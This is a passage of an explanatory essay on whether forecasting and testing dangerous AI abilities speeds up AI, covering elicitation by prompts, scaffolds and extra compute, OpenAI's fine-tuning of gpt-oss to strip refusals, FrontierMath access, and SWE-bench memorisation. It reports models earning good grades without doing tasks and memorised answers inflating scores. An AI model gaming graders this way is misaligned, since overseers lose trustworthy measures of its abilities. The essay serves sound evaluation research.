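A warning may also be possible while a model is still training. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 very small models that differed only in their random starting points, and predicted when each would learn to continue a pattern from earlier in the text. The models first formed a component that connects each token to the previous one, a median of 975 training steps (about 15% of the run) before they learned the ability. A forecast based on the loss was equally good at ranking the models by when they would learn it, but gave only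 50 steps' notice.

Howe then fixed the rule in advance and tested it on new kinds of model and data. The ability arrived within the predicted range in 19 of 20 runs. But in an artificial language where the component was useful for something else, the alarm went off in all ten models that could not acquire the ability. Howe solved this by also requiring early signs of the behaviour itself. The fixed delay of 975 steps between the alarm and the ability was also wrong when the speed of training changed, so he replaced it with a ratio, by which an ability whose alarm comes at step 5,000 should arrive at about step 5,950.

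Howe says his results do not establish that the method works on frontier models. He studied one harmless ability in tiny models, and researchers do not know what component, if any, comes before most of the abilities they worry about. He registered his tests in his own public repository, with no outside party to check them. He still offers AI companies a practical recipe. A developer could use it to pause a training run when the method predicts a dangerous ability, or to stop runs in which a valuable ability was not going to appear and give their chips to the others.

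Finding the component may be more useful to builders than the warning is. Howe removed repetition from the training text, and the resulting models could not learn the ability. Someone who knows what an ability depends on can remove that feature from the data or add more of it.

### Forecasts that come without a recipe

A calendar trend such as METR's time-horizon graph plots ability against date without identifying the cause of the improvement, so an engineer cannot use it to learn how to reach month-long tasks sooner. If such a trend speeds up AI, it does so by influencing investment and expectations.

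A law fitted to a developer's own training runs can also attract money, and it predicts what that money will buy. In the invented example, ten times as much computing power would cut the loss from 1.66 to 1.52 and raise success on the 20-step task from 26% to 34%. Managers can compare that improvement with the price of the chips. Snell and colleagues credit the science of predicting loss with much of the rapid improvement in language models, and say that investors are among those who need better forecasts. They do not measure how much slower progress would have been without it.

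Some researchers want to forecast danger without reference to training. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, define harmful uplift as people's performance on a harmful task with AI divided by their performance without it. If people succeed five times as often with a model's help, the uplift is 5. Trials with people take months, so the researchers propose using the results of past trials to learn how uplift depends on public benchmark scores. Testers could then estimate a new model's uplift from its scores, and run another trial if the estimate is too high. The researchers have not yet fitted such a formula. If the formula worked, a government would get an early warning, and a developer would learn little about training that it could not learn from the benchmarks.

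Amin (2026), in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, claims that a company can use public scores to decide what to change. He compared the programming and science scores of 34 models from ten developers and measured how far each model lay from the overall trend. From these gaps he inferred whether a company should retrain its model or wait for the next release. But he calls the measure "descriptive, not causal", and his prediction for a model's science score has a margin of about 16 percentage points either way. Different training choices could produce the same gap, so a rival is unlikely to learn how to build an ability from the scores alone.

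### What leading developers already know

One reply to these worries is that the leading companies have better scaling laws than anything outsiders publish. They can train as many small models as they need and record every detail, whereas most open series contain only three to five sizes, as Ruan and colleagues note. On this view, publication mainly helps smaller companies and academics catch up, without speeding up the leaders. Ruan and colleagues' method fits this view well, since a group with little money can use it with as few as 12 public models.

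Chinchilla shows that the reply has not always been true. Hoffmann and colleagues found that most large models of the time, including models from OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia and DeepMind itself, were trained on too little data. Some of these companies may have found the mistake privately before the paper came out, but it is hard to argue that the leaders had nothing to learn from one another's published scaling laws in 2022.

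Outsiders can't easily judge whether scaling laws still help developers build more capable models, because the companies keep the relevant laws secret. The companies have had years since Chinchilla to study their own training runs, which makes another discovery as simple and valuable less likely. Even laws that help only the companies that are behind could push the leaders to go faster.

The reply is weaker for forecasts that rely on fine-tuning. A leading company may know exactly how its loss falls with computing power and still lack good examples of a specialised dangerous task, such as a difficult step in a biology laboratory. If an outside team of experts wrote those examples to make a forecast, the company, or anyone else who obtained them, would gain training data that it could not get from its own scaling laws.

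## Whether elicitation reveals an ability or creates it

When Snell and colleagues fine-tuned weak models on a task, the models began to do it at a smaller scale than they otherwise would have. One could say the fine-tuning uncovered an ability the models already had, or gave them a new one. The difference affects how much harm a tester can do. A tester who uncovers an ability reports something the model's users might have discovered anyway, whereas creating one makes the model more dangerous, and someone could copy the data or software that did it.

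Most elicitation falls somewhere between revealing an ability and creating it. Asking what the tester had to add to the model helps to place a technique in that range: a few words, a way to recognise a right answer, tools, more computing power or new training data.

### One scale for different techniques

Researchers often test a new prompt on one benchmark and a new scaffold on another, which makes the improvements hard to compare. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) converted such improvements into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which a developer would have to increase a model's training computation to get the same improvement without the technique. To calculate it, researchers measure the model's score with the technique, estimate how much training computation a similar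 model would need to reach that score without it, and divide that estimate by the amount used to train the original model.

Their example is Toolformer, a small model that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. Its training took about 1.5 × 10²² calculations. On tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and dates, it beat GPT-3, whose training took about 3.1 × 10²³, or about 21 times as many. Because Toolformer did better than GPT-3 rather than equally well, the gain from fine-tuning was equivalent to increasing training computation by at least about 21 times.

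The same model had a compute-equivalent gain of at least 7 on another set of questions but no gain in translation, even though one of its tools was a translator. The measure therefore shows how much a technique helps on a particular task, while more training tends to improve a model at many things at once.

Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues surveyed had gains above 5, and some above 20. Fine-tuning a model to use them typically cost less than 1% as much as its original training. The figures came from other researchers' experiments on models from 2023 or earlier, and Davidson and colleagues were not confident in any single figure. They could not calculate a gain for tasks that a plain language model cannot attempt, such as running laboratory equipment.

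The measure shows how large an improvement is but not where it came from. If Toolformer gets a sum right by using a calculator, it has learned when to use the calculator rather than how to do the sum.

### Prompts and the risk of supplying the answer

A prompt does not change the model itself. In research that Davidson and colleagues reviewed, putting a few worked examples of step-by-step reasoning in the prompt improved the 62-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM on two sets of mathematics problems. This helped more than expanding the model to 540 billion parameters, which makes the compute-equivalent gain about 9. The examples did not contain the answers to the new problems, so the ability to solve them came from the model. However, the model had to write up to ten times as much text for each answer.

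Step-by-step reasoning also helped with common-sense questions and letter puzzles, though by very different amounts. It usually helped larger models more, so a prompt that doesn't help one model may work well on a larger successor.

A prompt can also contain part of the solution. Before GPT-4 wrote to the TaskRabbit worker, the testers had hinted that the worker might be a useful resource. In *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes*, Filan asked Barnes, METR's founder, how testers can know they aren't supplying the ability they then observe. She answered that testers should do all elicitation on one set of tasks and measure the model's performance on another. With 50 tasks, for example, they might use 10 to find a good prompt and keep the other 40 for the final score.

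Invented results for such a test could look like this:

| What the tester adds | Successes on the 10 tuning tasks | Successes on the 40 test tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 8 |
| A general instruction to check each step | 6 | 22 |
| Hints about the tuning tasks | 9 | 8 |

Telling the model to check each step raises its success rate on the test tasks from 20% to 55%. Anyone could add this instruction to every prompt, so it is fair to count the improvement as part of what the model can do. The hints produce the best score on the tuning tasks but have no effect on the others, because they only pass on the tester's knowledge of those ten tasks.

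This works only if the tuning tasks and test tasks differ enough. If all 50 tasks come from the same hacking competition, a trick that suits that competition will appear general. Barnes said the tuning tasks should ideally differ from the test tasks about as much as the test tasks differ from the real activity that worries the testers.

Her team did not follow this rule with GPT-4, and she called the team's method "not very rigorous". The testers could not fine-tune the model, so they corrected by hand some mistakes that they expected developers to fix soon. For example, GPT-4 was bad at using websites, so a person acted as its browser and described each page to it. This kind of help can show whether a single weakness is holding the model back, but not what the model can do alone. When the testers removed one obstacle, GPT-4 usually ran into another, which suggested that it was far from being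 able to do the dangerous tasks.

AISI's July 2025 elicitation protocol is a checklist that addresses similar concerns. Researchers establish a baseline, choose the type of analysis and run a pilot study. They also have to prevent data leakage, which would include test answers getting into the tuning material. AISI asks its staff to report failed techniques as well as successful ones, so that colleagues do not repeat the failures.

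AISI also warns that current elicitation methods often transfer poorly between models and tasks. Testers may therefore have to start again with each new model, but a published technique may also be of little use to someone with a different model or aim.

### Repeated attempts and scaffolds

A model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts can produce a right answer, but someone or something still has to recognise it. In one experiment that Davidson and colleagues surveyed, researchers trained a second model to judge solutions to mathematics problems and had it choose the best of 100. This improved performance as much as increasing training compute more than 26-fold would have, although each answer took about 200 times as much compute to produce. Much of the added ability came from the judge. The method should work on any task for which a good judge exists.

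A scaffold can improve a model's results far more than extra attempts do. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe a test in which GPT-4 Turbo had to exploit a common type of memory flaw in software. It initially exploited only 5% of the flaws. With a new scaffold from a project called Naptime, the same model exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them after several attempts. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that a test can establish a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper bound, because nobody can rule out a better scaffold.

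GPT-4 Turbo itself did not change between the two results, so in that sense it already had the ability. But using the ability also required the scaffold, which took skill to build.

Scaffolds still matter for newer models. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models in three scaffolds on general office-style tasks, such as finding facts on the web and reading files. In one scaffold, the model acted, saw the result and acted again in a simple loop. In another, it wrote a plan before starting. The third divided the work between a planner, a worker and a reviewer.

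On the harder tasks, the gap between Claude Opus 4.7's best and worst scaffolds was 28 percentage points. That figure leaves out runs affected by a software fault; counting them as failures reduces the gap to 14 points. Among the three Anthropic models, the most capable one, Opus, gained the most from the elaborate scaffolds on these tasks, contrary to Starace's prediction that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold. The simple loop used a different web tool from the other two scaffolds, so some of the gap may reflect the tools rather than how the scaffold organised the work.

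The scaffold with a planner, worker and reviewer beat the simple loop on the harder tasks with Anthropic's models, but not with Google's or OpenAI's. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found similarly uneven results in a public leaderboard of 18 models. Switching from a general scaffold to a specialised one helped some models and harmed others on the set of tasks that Starace used, but on a set of scientific tasks, a specialised scaffold made every model more accurate and cheaper to run.

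Gundlach and colleagues found that, in the most extreme cases, a better scaffold achieved the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. They estimate that the price of a given level of performance normally falls about tenfold a year, so a hundredfold saving equals roughly two years of progress. They caution that specialised scaffolds may fit their benchmarks too closely to work elsewhere. Barnes's separate test tasks are meant to detect this problem.

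Leading companies put a lot of work into their own scaffolds, but good outside testers may get about as much out of a model as its developer's product does, at least on software tasks. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found that Anthropic's and OpenAI's commercial coding agents did not give their models, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, longer time horizons than METR's default scaffolds did. Gundlach and colleagues found that Claude Code did exceptionally well with Claude models on one benchmark, but they compared it with a general-purpose scaffold, while METR used scaffolds it had developed for its own testing. If good testers can match the companies' products, the companies probably learn little from the testers' scaffolds, though people who have only a basic scaffold could still benefit from them.

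### Letting a model compute for longer

A tester can also give a model more computation for each task, so that it can explore more options and correct more mistakes. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased the best recent models' time horizon on cyber tasks, measured at an 80% success rate, from roughly 2 hours to 14.

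AISI also tested models on a simulated network attack, which it estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. Anyone who had stopped the test before that point would have concluded that the models could not do it.

Giving a model extra computing power is the clearest case of revealing an ability, because the tester adds nothing else. The method works well across programming, mathematics and cyber tasks, where a model can check its own work. But on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual computing budget. AISI thinks extra computation helps little where a model gets weak feedback or none.

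The budget affects forecasts too. Among models from the past year, AISI found that the trend in cyber ability was about 60% steeper with the larger budget. If task lengths doubled every five months with the smaller budget, for example, they would double about every three with the larger one. A forecaster who always tests with the same small budget could underestimate both present ability and its growth.

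Reasoning models combine longer computation with extra training. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) compared OpenAI's o1 with GPT-4o, its likely predecessor. It estimated that GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much training computation to match o1 on a test of difficult science questions. Estimates for other tests and for Anthropic's models ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of about 10.

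From the Anthropic models, Epoch AI estimated that training and longer thinking contributed about equally to the gain. The two effects multiply, so in a tenfold gain, each would contribute a factor of about three. Epoch AI calls its estimates highly uncertain. It had few models to compare and had to assume that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added.

The gain was also more general than the gains from many earlier techniques. Only about 10% of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement, though benchmarks tend to contain easily checked problems, which suit reasoning models.

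### Fine-tuning a model to do harm

Fine-tuning can reveal an ability or create one, and the amount of training needed is some evidence of which it did. Davidson and colleagues estimated that fine-tuning OpenAI's InstructGPT to follow instructions improved it at that task as much as training with over 3,900 times the compute would have. They found no gain on many other language tests. The fine-tuning used only about 0.3% as much compute as the original training. It seems unlikely that so little training taught the model to write an essay or a summary. The model could probably already write them but did not reliably do so when asked.

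A model may refuse a dangerous request even though it has the knowledge to answer. Training that removes the refusal reveals that knowledge, while training on expert examples may add knowledge the model lacked.

OpenAI tried both kinds of training in 2025, before it released its open-weight model gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested how dangerous an attacker could make the model. Anyone can retrain an open-weight model, and its developer cannot take it back, so a test of the released version alone could be misleading. They imagined an attacker with technical expertise and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cyber-attack.

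Wallace and colleagues compared the fine-tuned model with OpenAI's o3, a closed model that the company had judged to be below its "High" threshold for dangerous ability in both areas. Overall, it did worse than o3. In biology it matched or slightly outperformed other open-weight models, so they concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little to the biological abilities already available but would not substantially advance the frontier. The result contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

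The model's scores in biology rose substantially during fine-tuning, partly because it stopped refusing and partly because it became more capable. On one set of questions, the released version scored zero only because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version beat human experts. The fine-tuned version was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even though Wallace and colleagues had trained it for this task. Asking it many times and taking the most common answer did not help in biology either.

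Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the other open-weight models, so the comparison probably overstates the danger of gpt-oss relative to them. But OpenAI's "worst case" was only the worst that its own team could achieve at the time, and people can keep a downloaded model for years and apply techniques that nobody had in 2025. OpenAI also had an interest in a result that allowed the release, although it supplemented its own tests with others run with SecureBio, a non-profit. The fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 on those tests.

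To get this answer, OpenAI had to build a more dangerous version of its own model. It did not release that version, and it described its methods only in outline. That outline gave enough detail for the finding to be useful to people deciding whether to release similar models.

Barnes suggested that fine-tuning could also provide evidence of a real limit. Testers could collect examples of a decision that a dangerous task requires, such as recognising when to abandon a failed plan and start again. If the model could not learn to make that decision even with direct training, they could be more confident that it could not do the whole task. In practice the method seldom gives this reassurance because, according to Barnes, models usually do about as well as people once they have a reasonably large set of examples.

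### Whether it is better to use up an overhang early

Suppose testers discover an easy way to make existing models much better at breaking into computers. On one view, finding it early is good. Developers can strengthen their safeguards while the models are still fairly weak, and the next model will be less of a surprise because its developers will already have made this improvement. Christiano's break-even arithmetic depended on this second benefit.

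The opposing view is that publishing the technique gives the improvement to everyone at once. Davidson and colleagues note that very few organisations can afford to train a frontier model, while many can afford a technique that costs less than 1% as much. Because someone may improve a model after release, they suggest that developers leave a safety buffer by applying safeguards before the model reaches the level they consider dangerous. A buffer allows for an overhang without anyone having to elicit it, but unless somebody has tried to, developers can only guess how large the buffer should be.

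The recent measurements weaken the idea that early elicitation reduces the overhang of undiscovered abilities. AISI found that newer models benefit more from additional computation than older ones, and Starace found that scaffolds do not generally matter less in better models. If each new model brings its own undiscovered abilities, eliciting those of today's models will not prevent a surprise next year. Testing would still provide a warning, but testers would have to repeat it for each new model.

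It is also unclear how much overhang testers can find. Before GPT-4 came out, Barnes's team forecast how quickly the public would get it to do things the team had thought impossible. The public found fewer such abilities than the team had expected. A much larger overhang became apparent later with reasoning models, when OpenAI got a roughly tenfold gain with what Epoch AI thinks was less than 20% more training computation. But exploiting that overhang took a developer's access and expertise. In an online debate, one participant argued that METR's efforts to improve scaffolds had achieved less than waiting six months for a better model.

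If that is typical, outside testers can neither use up the largest gains nor give them away. Naptime is an important exception because it turned near-total failure into complete success without further training. Scaffolds may be more likely to produce large gains in specialised areas like cyber-attack, where developers have put less effort into improving the model than they have in ordinary programming.

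Some researchers limit their own work because of these concerns. One who was testing whether language models could do science wrote on a web forum that he wanted to measure this ability without improving it. He was comfortable giving the model a few examples or fine-tuning it in standard ways, but he thought that repeatedly refining the scaffold would count as improving the ability, and he especially did not want to publish the results of such work. He had no strong reason to think he would discover anything important.

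Another participant replied that the researcher was worrying about the wrong thing. A hard benchmark, or a good result on one, can persuade companies that a line of research is working, and the participant thought only an extraordinarily good scaffold would have as much influence. The researcher accepted that this might be true but was sceptical of any argument that would rule out testing altogether. His caution also carried a risk, because if he stopped refining the scaffold too soon, he might report that models could not do science when they could.

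How much difference such restraint makes depends on whether others would soon find the same technique. The best evidence that they would is Christiano's claim that several people independently got GPT-3 to reason step by step within two months of its release. Davidson and colleagues mention that in 2021 Maxwell Nye and colleagues had a model write intermediate results on a "scratchpad" before answering. The following year, Jason Wei and colleagues published their paper on prompting models to reason step by step, which is now called chain-of-thought prompting. The second group may have built on the first group's work, so the two papers do not establish independent discovery.

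Several people may have found step-by-step reasoning separately, but it takes only a sentence or a few examples to try. A tester who keeps a prompt like that secret probably delays its use by weeks. Withholding an expert scaffold for attacking software, the kind of technique Shevlane and colleagues most wanted testers to guard, could delay its use for much longer.

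## Whether tests of dangerous abilities become training material

To test whether an agent can write a small web service, a tester needs a task, a computer where the agent can run its program, and an automatic grader that checks whether the program works. A developer who wants to train a model by trial and error needs the same three things. The model attempts the task many times, the grader scores each attempt, and the developer adjusts the model to make successful behaviour more likely.

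People who build RL environments treat evaluation and training as interchangeable uses. AI Engineer (2025) defines an environment as a scaffold plus tasks and rewards, and lists both evaluation and training among its uses. Sequoia Capital's *Building the GitHub for RL Environments* says that an environment made for evaluation can also be used for training.

The grader is often hard to get right. Environment builders told Epoch AI that models find ways to earn a good grade without doing the task, and that stopping this takes many rounds of revision. A tester who publishes a reliable grader therefore saves developers from doing that work or paying for it.

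A test influences later models most directly when its problems get into the training data, on purpose or by accident. A developer can also commission hundreds of tasks similar to the ones that models fail. Or it can train several small models in different ways, run the test on each, and use the best-scoring method to train its next large model.

Choosing designs by their test scores can raise the score whether or not the model improves. Suppose a developer compares 20 designs on a test with 100 questions, and every design has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly. Luck typically shifts each score by about five percentage points, so the best of the 20 will score about 59% on average. On new questions, that design would score about 50%. But if some designs are better than others, the developer will tend to pick one of those, and it will also do better on new questions.

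### What OpenAI could see of FrontierMath

FrontierMath tests mathematics rather than a dangerous ability, but the dispute over who could use it is unusually well documented publicly. Epoch AI introduced the benchmark in November 2024, with original problems from more than 60 mathematicians. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that earlier models had solved at most 2% of the problems. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved 25.2%. The same day, Epoch AI added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for supporting the benchmark.

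Many of the mathematicians had not known about OpenAI's involvement. They had signed agreements to keep the problems confidential, and most reportedly believed that only Epoch AI would use their work. One contributor complained publicly in January 2025, and Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologised.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It could see the problems and solutions, except for a held-out set of 50, for which it would receive only the problems. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. OpenAI could therefore run the test on its own experimental models, while its rivals could not run it on theirs.

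Epoch AI also needed OpenAI's permission to make the partnership public. It asked before the November launch and received permission shortly before the o3 announcement. But the contract had always allowed it to tell contributors that an AI company was paying for the work. Epoch AI had told some of them, without naming the company, and admitted that it should have informed them more systematically.

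Besiroglu said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the FrontierMath problems. Meyer (2025), in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*, reported that OpenAI had not yet said whether it had used its access in training o3. Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, wanted the company to disclose any direct or indirect training on the material, including on variations of it. An OpenAI researcher said publicly that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3 at all.

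As Besiroglu described it, the promise covered training but not the use of scores to choose between designs. Some critics considered that use the greater danger. A developer that owns the test can run it on dozens of small models to find out which changes help, while one that has to ask an outside tester for each score will mostly learn how good its finished models are. Others replied that OpenAI already had plenty of difficult problems, and that informing the public was worth some acceleration. Nobody in the dispute measured how much the access helped OpenAI.

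There is no public evidence that OpenAI broke its promise. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, believed the o3 score was accurate, but said Epoch AI could not vouch for it before testing the model on the held-out set. Epoch AI was still developing that set. Besiroglu had described it as if it already existed and called it unseen by OpenAI, although OpenAI was going to receive the problem statements.

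Even when complete, a held-out set of 50 problems could settle only part of the question. Suppose a model can really solve 25% of both the 250 problems that OpenAI could see in full and the 50 held-out ones. Chance could easily produce a gap of up to about 13 percentage points between the two scores. Comparing the scores would probably expose a model that had memorised most of the answers, but not one that had memorised a few. It also wouldn't show whether OpenAI had used the test to choose a better design, because a real improvement would raise both scores.

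Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about company funding and access before they took part. It continued to work with OpenAI, which commissioned harder problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* says OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of the benchmark. Epoch AI had approached several potential funders before reaching the original agreement. Difficult tests are expensive, and the companies that can most easily pay for them can also use them to improve their models.

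### Scores that rise because models remember the answers

A model that has memorised a test's answers scores higher without gaining the ability the test is supposed to measure. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how this happened with a programming test that the company had helped create and used to track abilities under its Preparedness Framework.

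SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, each based on a real bug in one of 12 open-source programs. The model has to change the program so that it passes hidden tests. Human programmers had already published fixes for these bugs, so AI developers could easily collect the fixes along with other training text.

To find out whether models had memorised the fixes, OpenAI used GPT-5 to probe three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. GPT-5 had the answers and could try different approaches over 15 turns. For cases that looked like strong evidence of memorisation, another model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much of the answer. All three models could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for at least some tasks. Given only one task's identification number, Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the exact change to the program.

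Remembering a fix was especially useful when the checks were unfair. OpenAI examined 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one task, the checks required a specific function name that the description never mentioned. Yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of these, the model recalled when the program's developers had introduced a setting that the checks required but the description didn't mention.

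Those 31 tasks make up 6.2% of the test. The best published score had risen six percentage points in the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. If memory explains all 31 successes, it added about as much to the score as those six months of apparent progress. This does not prove that memory caused the rise, because earlier models may have remembered some answers too. But a forecaster who extrapolated these scores could easily have predicted the arrival of programming abilities too early.

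Memorisation alone does not bring a dangerous ability closer. A model that can recite the fix for an old fault may be unable to repair a new one. But an inflated score can still mislead investors and governments.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* rates the test as flawed. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, where it had found fewer and less serious signs of memorisation. But OpenAI later audited SWE-bench Pro and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were also broken.

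### Training that builds the ability

Training on similar tasks is different because the model may learn something it can use elsewhere. Companies now sell such tasks openly. Scale runs public benchmarks and also sells training data. Its catalogue, *Off-the-Shelf Frontier Data*, includes a product for training agents on freelance work such as animation and graphic design. Scale advertises the product for "hillclimbing" RLI, its own benchmark of such work. Hillclimbing means making repeated changes to a model to raise its score.

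Scale says it keeps its training data separate from its test problems. If so, customers cannot teach their models the answers, but the models still practise the kind of work the test measures. The catalogue also includes realistic hacking tasks. Scale offers these to qualified organisations to measure a model's offensive ability before release, but a buyer with a suitable grader could train a model on the same tasks.

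To show that training has built an ability, researchers need separate test tasks, as Barnes recommended for elicitation. Snell and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments came close to this, but their test examples were of the same kind as the training examples, so the results are weaker evidence of whether the ability would carry over to different work.

Training environments can produce large gains on a narrow task. NVIDIA's *How to Run an Autoresearch Workflow with RL Agent Skills* describes how an AI coding agent created a visual counting task and trained a small model on it, raising the model's accuracy from 25.0% to 96.9%. NVIDIA presented this as a demonstration of its software and did not report whether the model also improved at other visual tasks.

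TrustList's *Reific* (2026) reports a more relevant but weaker claim by Reific, a start-up that makes environments with live data. The company says that training an open model in these environments raised its success rate on unseen tasks from 25.6% to 39.5%, without making it worse on general benchmarks. No independent group has confirmed this, and Reific has an interest in a good result.

Training a model on a task does not always make it an expert, as Wallace and colleagues found when they trained gpt-oss on laboratory procedures. A test in a field like that may help developers less than one in programming, where a grader can check thousands of attempts automatically.

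None of these studies measured how much a published test of dangerous abilities adds to the training material developers already have. Researchers could train one copy of a model on the test's tasks and another on the same number of ordinary tasks, then test both on new dangerous tasks from a different source. The difference in their scores would show what the published test had added. The experiment would require building a more dangerous model, so starting with a harmless specialist skill would be safer.

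### METR's tasks as a target

*How to game the METR plot* argues that a developer could have raised its models' time horizons in 2025 by training them on a small range of tasks. The best models that year mostly had time horizons of one to four hours, and METR's data contained only 14 tasks of that length. Solving one more of these tasks raised a model's success rate on the group by about seven percentage points. According to METR's public descriptions, most of the 14 tasks involved hacking competitions or machine-learning engineering. A developer could write similar tasks itself or pay a contractor for them.

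The results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet show how much a few tasks could matter. It succeeded on roughly 60% of tasks that took people one to two hours, but on none of the six that took two to four hours, most of which were hacking exercises. The post speculates that Anthropic had avoided training the model in hacking for safety reasons. If that is right, Anthropic's caution about one dangerous skill lowered a figure that many people read as a measure of general ability.

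The post points out that OpenAI had openly said it was targeting these skills in its Codex programming models. Such training may produce real ability in hacking or machine learning, but the graph would then overstate progress in other kinds of work.

One of the METR paper's authors replied that the limited number and range of tasks was near the top of his own list of reasons people misinterpret time horizons. Another METR employee showed that the exponential trend did not depend on the particular curve METR had fitted to each model's results. METR had also reported the uncertainty in its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

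Some of METR's longest tasks come from RE-Bench, which METR built to measure how well AI systems do AI research. It has seven research-engineering tasks, such as making a program run faster on a graphics chip. METR compared AI agents with 61 human experts, who made 71 attempts, and published the environments.

Publishing RE-Bench lets other researchers check the test and use it on their own models. It also lets a developer train a model on the tasks, and the resulting skills would help build the next model. But the seven tasks offer little variety, and a leading company's own research supplies many more problems of this kind. RE-Bench is probably more useful as training material to smaller groups without such a supply. They may benefit most from seeing how METR designed and graded the tasks, because they could then write more in the same style.

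### Tests that are harder to misuse

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), published in 2024, limits the danger by using safer questions. Its 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity cover knowledge close to what someone would need for an attack, but exclude material judged too sensitive to publish. A model that does well is more likely to have the dangerous knowledge too, but a model trained on the questions should mostly learn the safer facts around it.

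This protection weakens the measurement, because a model could learn the safer facts from textbooks without knowing how to do anything dangerous. If a developer trains on the published questions, the score becomes an even poorer guide to dangerous knowledge. Multiple-choice questions also don't test whether a model can carry out a long task, although this makes them less useful for training dangerous agents.

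By contrast, the Virology Capabilities Test's creators reported the results but withheld the questions from the public. The questions cover practical problems in virus laboratories, and some require a model to interpret an image. Much of this practical knowledge rarely appears in textbooks, so the questions and answers would be valuable training material.

Withholding questions makes errors harder for outsiders to find. Experts checked FrontierMath's problems, but in June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 135 of the original 350 and removed another 12, or 42% in total. Private tests can also leak during use, because testers usually send the questions to a model on the developer's computers. The developer could keep a record of them unless it has agreed not to or the tester can run the model elsewhere.

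A marker string, or canary string, offers some protection for a test that must be public. The test's creators put the same unusual sequence of characters in every file so that developers can remove any document containing it from their training data. OpenAI's audit recommended following this practice strictly and protecting published tests with passwords. A marker works only if developers look for it and people who copy the questions also copy the marker. A marker would have done little to protect SWE-bench, because the original fixes were online before anyone turned them into a test.

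These measures protect against different uses of a test:

| Protection | Training on the test itself | Training on similar tasks | Choosing designs by score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker string | Helps if developers filter their data | No protection | No protection |
| Developer sees the questions but not the answers | Makes training harder | Little protection, because the questions show what to imitate | Helps if only the tester can grade the answers |
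| Tester keeps the questions and runs the test | Strong protection unless the questions leak | Some protection, though a description may reveal the topics | Helps if the tester limits how often a developer can use the test |
| Safer proxy questions | Reduces what a model can learn | Reduces what a model can learn from close imitations | No protection |

Keeping the questions private and limiting the number of tests offers the broadest protection, but it requires a tester that can refuse a developer's requests. This is difficult when the developer paid for the test and owns the questions.

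### From measuring AI to selling training environments

In April 2025, three former Epoch AI employees founded Mechanize, a company that makes training environments. In *Announcing Mechanize Inc*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) said they would build simulated workplaces, benchmarks and training data to enable "the full automation of the economy". Besiroglu had apologised three months earlier for the secrecy over FrontierMath.

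Mechanize now says that it sells environments to leading AI companies, which use its grades as rewards during training. It currently focuses on software engineering. According to its job advertisement *Software Engineering Intern*, each task combines a prompt, an environment and an automated grader, and developers use the tasks both to train and to evaluate models.

The announcement angered people who had seen Epoch AI as part of the effort to make AI safer. Dyos (2025) reported in *A tech founder is getting skewered online after announcing his startup aims* that Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, called Besiroglu a traitor. Another critic thought the company's founding nearly confirmed that Epoch AI's research had been feeding directly into work on frontier capabilities. In an online discussion, some people asked whether donors who wanted to reduce AI risks had helped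 train the founders of a company that would speed up AI.

The founders thought that speeding up automation would do good because it could bring abundance, higher living standards and new products. They argued that most of AI's value would come from doing ordinary jobs rather than from "geniuses in a data center", and they saw a large market, since workers worldwide earn about $60 trillion a year. Besiroglu said that wages could rise for work that AI cannot do, and that if wages fell, people would still have other income, such as rent, dividends and government welfare.

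Some commenters thought the accusation of betrayal was unfair because the founders had openly doubted the usual arguments about AI risk. Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, said its staff held a range of views and that he had become more sceptical of the risk as he learned more. One investor in Mechanize was more worried about AI geniuses than about economically useful AI. Another commenter replied that the two were hard to separate, because automating the economy would speed up AI research. Mechanize's decision to start with software engineering supports this reply, since AI companies depend on software engineers to build new models.

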